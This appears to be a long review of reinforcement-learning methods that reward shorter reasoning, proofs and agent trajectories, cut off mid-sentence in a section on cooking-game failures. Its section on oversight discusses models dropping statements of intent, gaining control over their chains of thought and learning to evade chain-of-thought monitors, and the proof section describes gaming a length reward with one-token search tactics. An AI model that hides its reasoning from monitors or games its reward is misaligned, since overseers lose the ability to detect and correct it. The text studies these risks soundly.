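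Some researchers also see brevity as a sign of understanding. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, argue that once a model has mastered a method for solving a problem, a more efficient version of that method must exist. If so, training for brevity might improve reasoning on new problems.

Token count is a weak measure of simplicity. Suppose a model can reliably multiply 17 by 24 only by adding partial products, 340 + 68 = 408. A chain that just states 408 is shorter, but a model that learns to skip the partial products will probably get the next multiplication wrong. Chains of equal length can also differ in structure. One 30-token chain might work out both partial products while another restates the question twice, and a length penalty would score them the same.

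### Penalising length only after mastery

Li and colleagues first train a model on verifiable reward alone. In the compression stage that follows, the model makes eight attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns

reward = correct − gate × penalty

where "correct" is 1 or 0, and the gate is 1 if all eight attempts succeed and 0 otherwise. Attempts no longer than the group's median length have no penalty. For a longer attempt of length L, the penalty is

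penalty = (L − median) / (longest − median)

Suppose all eight attempts succeed, with lengths of 4,000, 5,000, 6,000, 7,000, 9,000, 10,000, 12,000 and 18,000 tokens. The median is 8,000, and GRPO's formula gives these advantages:

| Length (tokens) | Penalty | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 7,000 (four attempts) | 0 | 1 | +0.65 |
| 9,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.04 |
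| 12,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.58 |
| 18,000 | 1 | 0 | −2.42 |

If one of the eight had failed, the gate would have removed the penalty from the whole group. This keeps the model from saving tokens by giving up on problems it hasn't learned to solve. The token count covers the whole response, so moving reasoning into the final answer doesn't avoid the penalty. The four shortest attempts all earn the same reward, so a very short guess has no advantage over an ordinary short solution. In the main experiment, 90% of each batch trained the model for correctness alone, to preserve its ability on harder problems.

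The researchers also tried cutting attempts off at the target length instead of penalising them. Training became unstable, and the model wrote longer responses on average, many with meaningless repetition.

The gate is less strict than it looks, because a model that solves a problem 90% of the time still has a 43% chance of eight successes in a row. The median falls as long attempts become rarer, so it doesn't set a fixed minimum length. The longest attempt always receives the full penalty, even if only slightly longer than the rest, so the pressure to shorten continues even when there is little left to cut.

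In every run that continued long enough, accuracy collapsed, and it collapsed sooner when mastered problems made up more of each batch. The collapsed models gave wrong answers immediately, with no reasoning. Li et al. therefore stop compression when accuracy on validation problems starts a sustained decline while length is still falling.

The paper attributes the collapse to short failures earning more than correct answers with a length penalty. Its formula doesn't support this, because a failure earns 0 and a correct answer never earns less than 0. Two other points in the paper together give a more likely explanation. Shorter reasoning spreads from problems the model has mastered to harder ones, and once all eight attempts at a harder problem fail, the group produces no update that could push the model back towards longer reasoning.

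### The cost in accuracy

The main experiment trained MiMo-7B-RL, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 113,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy was down 0.3 percentage points when average response length had fallen by 19%, and down 2.7 points when it had fallen by 37.5%. Two runs with ungated penalties on responses above 18,000 or 26,000 tokens shortened responses more slowly and had a worse trade-off between length and accuracy. The gate may not account for all of the improvement, since the new method also set a separate length target for each problem.

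Li and colleagues then returned to training for accuracy alone. Compression had shortened the responses of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, by 21% and lowered its accuracy by less than a point. After 145 more steps of training for accuracy, its responses were 10% shorter than at the start. After a second round of both stages, its accuracy was just over a point higher than at the start, but its responses were only 3% shorter. MiMo-7B-RL also gained about a point, and its responses ended up 3% shorter.

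According to the paper's summary, responses become 20–40% shorter with comparable or higher accuracy. In these mathematics tests, however, the higher accuracy came only after most of the reduction in length had disappeared. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it also came after 425 more steps of accuracy training. A fair comparison would need another run with the same 425 steps but without compression, and the paper doesn't report one.

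### Penalising redundancy instead of length

Zhen and colleagues try to distinguish useful tokens from wasted ones. They split each response at the first sentence that states the correct answer and use a different penalty on each side. The reward is

R = correct × p_int × p_ext

where p_ext is the share of tokens up to and including that sentence, so a response that stops there gets the full 1. The other factor penalises repetition before the answer. A program slides a window over the sentences, converts each window's text into a vector, and averages the similarity s between neighbouring windows. Then

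p_int = 1 / (1 + e^(20(s − 0.7)))

This factor is 0.98 at s = 0.5 but only 0.12 at s = 0.8, so it barely penalises the moderate similarity that connected reasoning needs. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged s = 0.775 on MATH-500, and 45% of its tokens came before the end of that first correct sentence. A correct response with those values would earn 0.08, while one with the averages after training, 0.51 and 92%, would earn 0.90.

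With the external penalty alone, length fell at first and then rose again. The model can raise p_ext by writing more before the answer, because 500 surplus tokens are a third of the response after a 1,000-token solution but only a ninth after a 4,000-token one. Adding the internal penalty prevented the rebound. Zhen and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure can miss circular reasoning in varied wording, so the model might also avoid the penalty by paraphrasing. Wrong answers earn nothing, but the reward has no pass-rate gate, so on hard problems the model can still gain by trading some accuracy for brevity, as in the first section's example.

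The most informative comparison is with Laser-DE, which rewards correct answers that stay below a target length. These are simple averages over GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH-500 and AIME 2024:

| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None added | 64.9 | 4,595 |
| 1.5B | Laser-DE | 67.6 | 3,507 |
| 1.5B | Redundancy penalties | 67.6 | 2,698 |
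| 7B | None added | 78.2 | 3,640 |
| 7B | Laser-DE | 79.4 | 2,367 |
| 7B | Redundancy penalties | 78.0 | 2,181 |

Zhen and colleagues rank their method first at both model sizes, using a score that combines accuracy with brevity. On accuracy alone, the length-based method ties at the smaller size and leads by 1.4 points at the larger. The redundancy penalties produced shorter reasoning, but not higher accuracy than a reward based on length. The table has no run with the task reward alone, so it doesn't show whether either penalty caused the gains over the original models.

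Another experiment removed the two kinds of redundancy in turn. The external penalty cut the share of text after the answer to 9%, with almost no change in accuracy on the three benchmarks. This is reassuring, because the model has no confirmation that its first answer is right, so a penalty for checking correct answers could also have discouraged it from checking wrong ones. When the researchers then added the internal penalty, accuracy fell as repetition decreased, most on AIME 2024. They conclude that text before the answer is riskier to cut. That seems plausible, but the internal penalty was always added after the responses had been shortened, which may have contributed to the drop.

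### Brevity transfers better than accuracy

Training on mathematics clearly makes models briefer in other domains, but there is little evidence that it makes them more accurate there. Li et al. tested a MiMo-7B-RL checkpoint that had lost 3 points on AIME during compression:

| Benchmark | Domain | Change in length | Change in accuracy or score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | −31.7% | −1.7 |
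| MATH-500 | Mathematics | −41.6% | −0.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | −34.8% | −0.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | −33.4% | +1.1 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | −22.8% | +0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | −31.8% | +3.7 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | −22.1% | −1.3 |

Responses became at least 22% shorter on every benchmark. The average score on the five benchmarks outside mathematics rose by 0.8 points, but by only 0.1 without LiveCodeBench. Li and colleagues attribute the LiveCodeBench gain to the test's token limit. About 18% of the programs that had been too long fit within the limit after training and received full credit. Shorter responses are useful wherever such a limit applies, but this gain doesn't show that the model reasons better about code.

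Their experiment with MiMo-V2-Flash, a much larger model, fits this reading. They trained it to respond more briefly on programming tasks in which it used tools. Its LiveCodeBench responses became 24% shorter, while accuracy fell only from 76.2% to 76.0%. On GPQA Diamond, responses became 44% shorter and accuracy rose by 1.2 points. On AIME 2025, they became 25% shorter and accuracy fell by 1.2 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the model used 67% fewer tokens, but its success rate fell from 72.1% to 70.3%.

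Zhen and colleagues also tested their mathematics-trained models on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. Reasoning became much shorter on both benchmarks at both model sizes, and they describe accuracy as competitive rather than improved. They compared these results only with those of the original models, so the test doesn't show whether redundancy penalties transfer better than a plain length penalty.

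### Intrinsic dimensionality

If length says little about how well a style of reasoning will generalise, another measure might say more. In February 2026, Prasad and colleagues proposed intrinsic dimensionality, the count of trainable parameters mentioned earlier. They kept the model and the problems fixed and varied the style of the worked solutions used for training. The intrinsic dimensionality of the task, given a style, is

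d_int = min{d : A(d) ≥ τ}

where A(d) is the training accuracy that the model reaches with d trainable parameters, and τ is a threshold shared by all styles. The main experiments set τ at 90% of the best accuracy that any style achieved after one pass through the data with full capacity. To vary d, the researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of smaller matrices alongside each selected weight matrix.

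They compared 14 styles on GSM8K, using Gemma-3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The out-of-distribution tests were five sets of altered word problems, with changes such as new phrasing, irrelevant sentences or harder arithmetic. Five of the styles show how little length explains:

| Style of solution | Length (tokens) | Intrinsic dimensionality (millions) | Out-of-distribution accuracy (%) |
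|---|---|---|---|
| Very short, mostly equations | 43 | 533 | 19.2 |
| One or two sentences | 94 | 3.9 | 29.0 |
| Program that a computer runs | 189 | 1.5 | 43.4 |
| One or two sentences plus four irrelevant steps | 485 | 2,730 | 18.7 |
| Reasoning with frequent review | 547 | 2.1 | 40.1 |

The last two styles are similar in length, but one gives more than twice the accuracy of the other. The very short style needs over 100 times as many trainable parameters as the one-or-two-sentence style, probably because it leaves out steps that make the answer easier to learn.

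Across all 14 styles, the rank correlations with accuracy over the original and altered tests were:

| Measure | Gemma-3 4B | Gemma-3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower intrinsic dimensionality | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Lower perplexity per token | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Greater length | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Fewer total bits to encode the solution | −0.17 | −0.18 |

So the number of bits in a solution was a poor predictor, which is consistent with the Occam bound. But the comparison gives intrinsic dimensionality an advantage because, unlike length and perplexity, it is defined using accuracy on the training problems.

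The best style also depends on the task. A smaller test compared only four styles on puzzles such as rotating a coloured cube and continuing number sequences. Answering with no chain of thought had both the lowest intrinsic dimensionality and the highest accuracy.

Prasad et al. measured intrinsic dimensionality but did not use it as a training reward. They say optimising it directly would take a lot of compute, since each style needed a sweep of 30 training configurations for the 4B model. Intrinsic dimensionality also describes a whole set of solutions, so it can't rank eight attempts at one problem. Perplexity can rank them, but rewarding low perplexity would closely resemble the mean log-probability reward, which led to repetition.

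### What happens to oversight

People and automated monitors also read chains of thought to see what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves the plan out. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

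A length penalty could weaken this kind of monitoring, because a sentence about the model's intentions uses tokens without making the answer more likely to be correct. Li and colleagues found that during compression, full sentences turned into fragments such as "cosine even, sine odd", formulas ran into prose, and words like "but" and "however" became rarer. Most of these changes reversed when they trained for accuracy again. Zhen and colleagues argue that removing repetition makes it easier to find the steps that support an answer. Neither group tested whether a monitor caught more or fewer problems afterwards.

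Other parts of training may already be making oversight harder. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied two indirect signs of this: how well models reason without a chain of thought, and how far they can control what the chain contains. Better base models and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase models' control over the chain. They call these signs imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they scale. A length penalty might add to the problem by rewarding models for reasoning without writing it down.

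In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. One is that automated graders should not be able to see the chain of thought, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. OpenAI's own training has not always met this recommendation. Graders had access to the reasoning in some training of recent OpenAI models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with its analysis.

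The guideline affects the two compression methods differently. Zhen and colleagues' reward depends on the content of the reasoning, so a grader has to read it, whereas Li and colleagues' length penalty needs only a token count. That penalty can't punish a confession more than other text of the same length, but it still gives the model a reason to leave one out.

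## ProofOptimizer: rewarding shorter proofs that a checker accepts

Lean is a programming language in which people and models write mathematical proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it can verify that a shortened proof is still valid. No program checks whether a chain of thought shortened by a length penalty still supports its answer. Most Lean proofs consist of commands called tactics. Some tactics make one small change, such as rewriting an expression with a known equation. Others search for an argument. For example, `linarith` tries to combine linear equations and inequalities into the desired result.

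Reinforcement learning with Lean's proof check as a verifiable reward has produced strong provers, but their proofs can be very long. Seed-Prover's proof of problem 1 from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad has 4,357 lines and 16 times as many characters as the informal version. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) attribute this length to the reward, which is the same for a correct proof however many redundant steps it contains.

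Redundancy may even help a prover succeed, because the prover can list several tactics when it is unclear which will work. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) show an example in the first version of their paper, a proof by the prover Goedel-Prover-V2 with seven optional tactics in a row. When they used the same prover to repair failed attempts at shortening, most of the repaired proofs were longer than the originals.

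### How the reward works

ProofOptimizer is a language model with 7 billion parameters that receives a valid proof and tries to write a shorter one. Its measure of length is the number of Lean tokens, which are roughly the names, numbers and symbols in the proof. Comments and line breaks are free, and a long name counts the same as a short one. If Lean accepts the new proof and it is no longer than the old one, the model earns

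reward = (old length − new length) / old length

and otherwise it earns 0. (The 2025 version prints the subtraction the wrong way round, which would penalise every improvement.)

One theorem states that abc = −56, given three linear equations in a, b and c. The original proof takes 214 tokens to write b and c in terms of a, find all three values and multiply them. The shortened proof gets a = −4 with `linarith`, substitutes it, and finishes with `nlinarith`, a related tactic for nonlinear problems. It has 11 tokens, so the reward is (214 − 11) / 214 = 0.95.

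A failed attempt earns the same reward as an unchanged proof, which encourages the model to take risks. A rewrite with a 10% chance of removing 90% of the proof earns 0.09 on average, while a safe edit that removes 5% earns 0.05. Taking these risks does little harm in practice, because the old proof is still available if the new one fails.

To build the training set, the researchers had a model outline proofs of existing problems, then turned each step into a separate theorem, producing 518,000. They removed those that standard automation could prove, leaving 307,000. Goedel-Prover-V2 found proofs for 145,000 of these.

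The first stage of training was expert iteration, in which a model learns from its own best outputs. The model wrote four candidates for each proof. If the shortest candidate that Lean accepted was at least 20% shorter than the original, it became a training example. The next round started from the shortened proofs.

After two rounds, the researchers switched one copy of the model to reinforcement learning. They used GRPO with eight attempts per proof, but without dividing by the standard deviation. Take a 200-token proof for which four attempts are valid, with 40, 100, 160 and 180 tokens, and four are invalid:

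| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| 100 tokens | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 160 tokens | 0.2 | 0 |
| 180 tokens | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Invalid (four attempts) | 0 | −0.2 |

The 180-token proof is a valid improvement, but training makes it less likely because the average attempt saved more. Leaving out the division also keeps updates small when lengths differ only slightly, whereas dividing can cancel out the size of a length reward, as in the first section.

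### Larger savings, less variety

Gu and colleagues tested the models on proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2 from two benchmarks. The 194 proofs from miniF2F, which consists largely of school competition problems, averaged 334 tokens. The 75 from PutnamBench, based on a university competition, averaged 1,468. The table gives the average percentage of each proof removed, after a simple program had deleted tactics that did nothing:

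| Model | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before shortening was trained | 17.6 | 56.2 | 3.9 | 20.5 |
| Two rounds of expert iteration | 45.1 | 70.6 | 6.9 | 24.7 |
| Three rounds of expert iteration | 49.0 | 72.3 | 8.2 | 26.3 |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6 | 70.9 | 14.9 | 21.1 |

On miniF2F, the model trained with reinforcement learning shortened proofs by 63.6% in one attempt, compared with 49.0% for the model trained with three rounds of expert iteration. With 32 attempts, it did slightly worse, at 70.9% against 72.3%. Reinforcement learning started from the model produced by two rounds of expert iteration. Compared with that model, the best-of-32 result hardly changed on miniF2F but fell by 3.6 points on PutnamBench. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training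 runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Gu and colleagues describe this as a collapse in diversity. GRPO raises the average reward of a single attempt, which can discourage rewrites that rarely work but shorten the proof a lot when they do. Suppose a safe rewrite removes 60% of a proof and works 90% of the time, while a risky one removes 90% and works 5% of the time. The safe rewrite removes an average of 54% per attempt and the risky one 4.5%, so GRPO favours the safe one. But over 32 attempts, the risky rewrite has an 81% chance of working at least once, and its best result removes 73% on average, compared with 60% for the safe rewrite. Expert iteration probably preserves more variety because it trains on the best of four attempts, so a risky rewrite that works once still becomes a training example.

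Variety matters because Lean can pick out the best of many attempts. The researchers therefore got their shortest proofs from the model trained with three rounds of expert iteration, repeatedly giving it its best result to shorten further. After six rounds of 64 attempts and two of 1,024, the average length fell from 334 tokens to 75 on miniF2F and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench. They also shortened four of Seed-Prover's Olympiad proofs by 44% to 54%, using about 3,000 GPU-hours per problem. They shortened the proof of each intermediate theorem separately, so they could not make further cuts by reorganising the argument or reusing lemmas.

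PutnamBench also tests whether the model can shorten longer proofs than it trained on, since its proofs are about four times as long as those in training. With one attempt per proof, reinforcement learning raised the reduction in length from 6.9% to 14.9%, although progress during training was uneven. But a model that is better at shortening existing proofs is not necessarily better at finding new ones.

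### Do shorter proofs train better provers?

Gu and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment. They took proofs written by Goedel-Prover-V2, which averaged 147 tokens, and used ProofOptimizer to shorten them to an average of 85. They then trained one copy of their base model to imitate the original proofs and another to imitate the shortened ones, and measured how many miniF2F problems each could solve within 32 attempts.

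The model trained on the shortened proofs did about 2% better. The plotted scores lie around 59% to 63%, and the paper doesn't specify whether the 2% is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. Even two percentage points would be only about five of the 244 problems in each half of miniF2F. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and report no repeated runs or error bars for this comparison.

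The comparison's main strength is that both runs used the same problems and starting model. The original proofs caused occasional spikes in the training loss, but lowering the learning rate reduced the spikes without improving accuracy, so unstable training probably doesn't explain the difference. ProofOptimizer's proofs may also be easier for the base model to imitate for reasons other than length, because ProofOptimizer started from that same model. This explanation is harder to rule out, but having ProofOptimizer rewrite the proofs without shortening them would help to separate the effect of length from these other effects. The base model had also seen miniF2F's problem statements during earlier training, which affects both runs equally but means the test problems were not entirely new.

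In this experiment, simplification improved the training data, but the prover learned by imitation and was not rewarded for short proofs. The result therefore gives only weak, indirect support for adding brevity to a prover's reward. A separate length baseline would add nothing here, because the rewarded property is length itself. The missing comparison is between provers trained with and without a length term in the reward.

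*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) rewards a prover for short proofs. It builds a proof as a tree, splitting a theorem into parts that it can prove separately, and the reward is minus the depth of the tree. If one tactic splits a proof into two branches of three tactics each, the proof has seven tactics but a depth of only four, so the reward favours splitting as well as brevity.

NanoProof also prunes its proofs before learning from them. It tries removing each tactic and applying a later one directly, keeps the change if the proof still works, and starts again. In one typical run, this simplified 59% of proofs longer than one tactic. However, Kripner and Straka didn't train a version without pruning or without the depth reward, so they can't tell whether either helped it prove more theorems.

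### What the checker cannot prevent

Because Lean checks the whole proof, ProofOptimizer can't earn a reward by deleting a step that the argument needs. This protection also depends on the software around Lean. Kripner and Straka found that Lean REPL, a tool for running Lean interactively, accepted some invalid proofs, so they rechecked every final proof as a standalone file. Gu and colleagues used a tool called SafeVerify on the shortened Olympiad proofs to confirm that the theorems were unchanged and that nothing had tampered with the checking environment.

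A model can still exploit the length measure while writing valid proofs. A tactic that starts a long search counts as one token, so replacing an explicit argument with a call to that tactic earns a large reward. This is the earlier problem of choosing a description language, because a proof's length depends on the tactics Lean provides. Many miniF2F proofs shrank to a single call to an automated tactic, which is quick to read but may not explain why the theorem is true. Gu and colleagues want proofs that people can understand, but they measured length and running time instead.

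Shortening a proof can also make it much slower to check. One theorem states that two positive whole numbers with greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112 add up to at least 72. The original proof considers 71 possible values of the first number and uses `omega`, a tactic for integer arithmetic, to rule out 69 of them. It then tries each possible value of the second number for the remaining two. ProofOptimizer deleted the call to `omega`. The new proof is shorter, but Lean has to check as many as 5,041 pairs of numbers instead of about 142, and this takes 74.6 seconds instead of 4.9.

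### Length against running time

Such cases are exceptions. Gu and colleagues found that, of the proofs shortened over eight rounds, 114 of 194 on miniF2F and 50 of 75 on PutnamBench became more than 10% faster. Shortening often removes slow, unnecessary work. One proof that checked hundreds of integers separately became a single call to `omega`, and its running time fell from 2.5 seconds to 0.5.

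In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) later ran each of the released proofs five times and got less favourable results. On PutnamBench, the shortened proofs took 21% less time on average. On miniF2F, they saved 0.97 seconds on average, but the average percentage change was a 13% increase. Both can be true because averaging percentages gives quick proofs as much weight as slow ones. If one proof goes from 10 seconds to 5 and another from 0.5 to 1.5, the average saving is 2 seconds, but the average change is a 75% increase.

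Gu and colleagues also optimised running time more directly. They used heartbeats, Lean's count of the work it does, and repeated the eight rounds of shortening while keeping the candidate with the fewest heartbeats instead of the fewest tokens. On miniF2F, the results were:

| Candidate kept in each round | Average reduction in length | Proofs over 10% faster | Proofs over 50% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
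| Fewest tokens | 87.9% | 114 of 194 | 56 of 194 |
| Fewest heartbeats | 81.3% | 138 of 194 | 81 of 194 |

The proofs chosen by heartbeats were still much shorter than their originals, and none was noticeably slower. They came from the same model, trained to reduce length, and only the way of choosing among its outputs changed. The researchers suggest that the same training could reward speed, but they did not try this.

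Lu and colleagues found a similar trade-off without training the language model that rewrites the proofs. Their system uses a separate search model, which they did train, to find rewriting strategies to give to the language model. When the system selected strategies for their relevance to the proof, with brevity as the goal, running time on miniF2F rose by an average of 104%. When it favoured strategies that had previously saved time, running time fell by an average of 30%. *Lean Pool* (2026), which describes an archive of formal mathematics, gives an example from a whole library, where contributors' shortened proofs needed less memory but took longer to build.

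Proofs also have to keep working when Lean changes. Lu et al. took miniF2F proofs written for one version and checked them in a version ten releases later. Of the 194 originals, 140 still worked, compared with 161 of ProofOptimizer's shortened proofs. On PutnamBench, however, the originals were more likely to still work, so shortening a proof doesn't reliably make it more robust. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) keeps a rewrite only if it improves a combined score for length and the computation needed to check it, and Lean accepts it in every required version.

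## ReuseRL: rewarding an agent for reusing its own routines

ProofOptimizer shortens each proof separately, so a step that appears in hundreds of other proofs counts the same as one that appears nowhere else. ReuseRL, which Xu and colleagues introduced in May 2026, penalises familiar steps less. It finds sequences of actions that recur in an agent's successful attempts, then penalises each success by the number of sequences needed to reproduce the whole attempt. Xu and colleagues expect agents to generalise better if their successes consist of a few reusable patterns.

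One of the test environments is a text simulator of household tasks from *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020). The agent is a language model that types commands such as "open drawer 1" and reads what happens. It has 50 steps to finish a task, and in the ReuseRL experiments it earns 10 points for success.

### From commands to phrases

A hand-written rule turns each command into one of five skills. In the paper's example, the task is to put a clean ladle on a countertop:

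| Command | Skill |
|---|---|
| Go to drawer 1 | Explore |
| Open drawer 1 | Explore |
| Take ladle 1 from drawer 1 | Take |
| Go to sinkbasin 1 | Transport |
| Clean ladle 1 with sinkbasin 1 | Transform |
| Go to countertop 1 | Transport |
| Put ladle 1 on countertop 1 | Deliver |

Going somewhere counts as Explore when the agent's hands are empty and as Transport when it is carrying something. Heating, cooling and cleaning all count as Transform.

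ReuseRL keeps a dictionary of phrases, each one to four skills long. Every individual skill is a phrase, and the trained agent's dictionary also contained Explore → Take, Transport → Transform and Transport → Deliver. Four of these phrases cover the ladle attempt: Explore, Explore → Take, Transport → Transform, and Transport → Deliver.

A failed attempt earns the usual 0. A successful one earns

reward = R − λ × (fewest phrases that cover the attempt) / T

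where R is the task reward of 10, λ is a weight of 10 and T is the limit of 50 steps. The ladle attempt therefore has a penalty of 10 × 4/50 = 0.8 and earns 9.2. Counting each skill separately would make the penalty 10 × 7/50 = 1.4.

Two attempts of equal length can have different penalties. Suppose that in another attempt the agent uses a ladle lying on a table, so it doesn't have to open the drawer, but it looks around after reaching the sink. This attempt also takes seven steps. Looking around separates Transport from Transform, so covering the attempt takes five phrases and the penalty rises to 1.0.

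The penalty has the most influence on tasks the agent has already mastered. If only one attempt in a group succeeds and its reward stays above 0 after the penalty, the size of the penalty doesn't change its advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If all four attempts in a group succeed, with 4, 4, 6 and 10 phrases, their advantages are +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63, and these come entirely from the differences in phrase count.

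### When a phrase earns its place

To build the dictionary, ReuseRL uses byte pair encoding, a compression algorithm that many language models also use to choose their tokens. It starts with the single skills and repeatedly proposes joining two phrases that often occur next to each other. It accepts the new phrase only if this reduces the total description length of the dictionary and the successful attempts:

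total bits = bits for the dictionary + (phrases used in all attempts) × log₂(phrases in the dictionary)

With five skills, storing a phrase of k skills takes k × log₂ 5 bits for the skills and 2 bits for its length, so a single skill takes 4.3 bits and a pair takes 6.6. Each phrase added to the dictionary also slightly increases the bits needed for every use of the dictionary, because choosing among six phrases takes 2.58 bits, compared with 2.32 for five.

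Suppose all the successes look like the ladle attempt, and the algorithm proposes Transport → Deliver:

| Number of successes | Total bits, single skills only | Total bits with the new phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.9 | 43.8 |
| 10 | 184.1 | 183.4 |
| 100 | 1,647 | 1,579 |

The phrase starts to save bits at the ninth success. A single training batch may contain too few successes for that, so Xu and colleagues add a buffer of the 256 most recent ones. Joining pairs one at a time can miss a better dictionary. In a test on short random sequences, this method came within 0.14% of the best dictionary that keeps every individual skill, but the best dictionary without that restriction was 3.3% shorter.

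The agent influences its own dictionary. A common sequence becomes a phrase, which lowers the penalty on attempts that contain it, and training then makes the sequence even more common. Voting rewards have a similar feedback loop, but ReuseRL builds its dictionary only from attempts that solved the task.

An agent could still lower its penalty by taking unnecessary steps. One learned phrase is Explore four times in a row. If the dictionary also has Explore → Explore but no phrase of exactly three Explores, searching three places takes two phrases and searching four takes one, so visiting an unnecessary fourth place would reduce the penalty by 0.2. In familiar rooms, successful ReuseRL attempts averaged 9.3 steps, and 14.4% of their actions were repeats, compared with 8.7 steps and 9.4% under a plain length penalty. This is what one would expect if ReuseRL leaves some wasted steps unpenalised,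 but it doesn't show that the agent was adding steps to reduce its penalty.

### A length penalty as a special case

If the dictionary contains only single skills, covering an attempt takes one phrase per step. The penalty is then λ times the number of steps divided by T, which is a plain length penalty. Xu and colleagues used this as their length baseline, applying it only to successes and with the same weight of 10, so the two methods differ only in the dictionary.

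Longer phrases also make the penalty smaller. In the ladle example it falls from 1.4 to 0.8, so ReuseRL might do better simply because its penalty is smaller. A length baseline with a weight of about 6 would test this.

The researchers trained every agent for 300 steps with GRPO, using models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters:

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms (%) | ALFWorld, new rooms (%) | TextWorld-Cooking (%) | Countdown (%) |
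|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.57 | 1.49 | 6.80 | 20.57 |
| Task reward only | 84.29 | 79.85 | 74.97 | 68.46 |
| Length baseline | 96.43 | 91.79 | 64.03 | 77.02 |
| ReuseRL | 97.14 | 93.28 | 81.73 | 80.37 |
| ReuseRL without the buffer | 93.57 | 89.55 | 83.50 | 68.94 |

ReuseRL beats both the task reward alone and the length baseline on every test when it uses the buffer. Without the buffer, it beats the length baseline only on TextWorld-Cooking.

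### Household tasks in new rooms

Each agent attempted every ALFWorld scene seven times, and a scene counted as solved if most attempts succeeded. In new rooms, the agent trained on task reward alone solved 107 of 134 scenes, the length baseline solved 123 and ReuseRL solved 125. Length therefore accounts for 16 of ReuseRL's 18 extra scenes, and the dictionary adds two. In familiar rooms, the dictionary adds one scene out of 140.

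Of the 938 attempts in new rooms, 231 failed with task reward alone, 71 with the length baseline and 50 with ReuseRL. ReuseRL therefore had 21 fewer failures than the length baseline, and tasks that require cleaning an object accounted for 13 of that difference. The length baseline failed 19 attempts at these tasks, and in all of them the agent never picked up the object. Xu and colleagues suggest that a penalty on every step discourages searching, whereas ReuseRL can count a search as one familiar phrase. That seems plausible, but the failures come from one trained agent per method, and because each scene was attempted seven times, two scenes could account for all 13.

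Brevity helps so much in ALFWorld because an agent there can fail only by running out of steps. Even when the agent trained on task reward alone succeeded, 23.5% of its actions had no effect and 40.4% were repeats. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness when they trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Their agents returned to places they had already visited far more often than they went to new ones.

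Fan et al. also show that an agent can overcome this weakness without a reward for reuse. GRPO succeeded in 63.7% of attempts in new rooms, averaged over three runs. GiGPO, which credits individual steps by comparing attempts that pass through the same state, reached 86.6%. Their own method, which uses a separate model to judge whether each step made progress, reached 92.9% when added to GRPO and 93.6% in its best combination. ReuseRL succeeded in 94.7% of individual attempts, after twice as many training steps. The comparison is approximate because the evaluations differ in their details, but it suggests that most of the gain in ALFWorld comes from wasting fewer steps.

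The new rooms are the only out-of-distribution test in the ReuseRL experiments. Shridhar and colleagues designed them with layouts and furniture that differ from those in training, but the tasks belong to the same six types. This is a reasonable test of reuse, since the agent needs to apply familiar routines in rooms it hasn't seen, but it doesn't show whether the agent can handle a new type of task.

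*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes a harder test in the same simulator, in which agents were trained on four task types and tested on the other two. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded on 58.1% of tasks that involved cooling an object and 36.0% of those that involved placing two objects. With meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to adapt to each task as it goes, the figures were 81.0% and 50.2%.

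This test would suit ReuseRL well. Its alphabet uses the same skill for heating and cooling, so practice at heating could produce the phrases that a cooling task needs. Placing two objects mostly requires repeating phrases that the agent already uses to place one. If rewarding reuse helps an agent apply its routines more widely, ReuseRL should beat the length baseline by more here than in new rooms.

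### The burned-food failure

In TextWorld-Cooking, the agent reads a cookbook, finds the ingredients, cuts and cooks them as the recipe requires, then prepares and eats the meal. The agent has 40 steps. Unlike in ALFWorld, one wrong action can end the game, because the agent cannot undo burning the food.

Here the length baseline scored 10.9 points below task reward alone, and burned food accounted for 74% of its failures. The trouble came from games in which an ingredient was already cooked, such as a roasted apple on the counter, while the cookbook still said to cook it. Cooking it again burns it. There were 260 such games among the 1,000 in the test:

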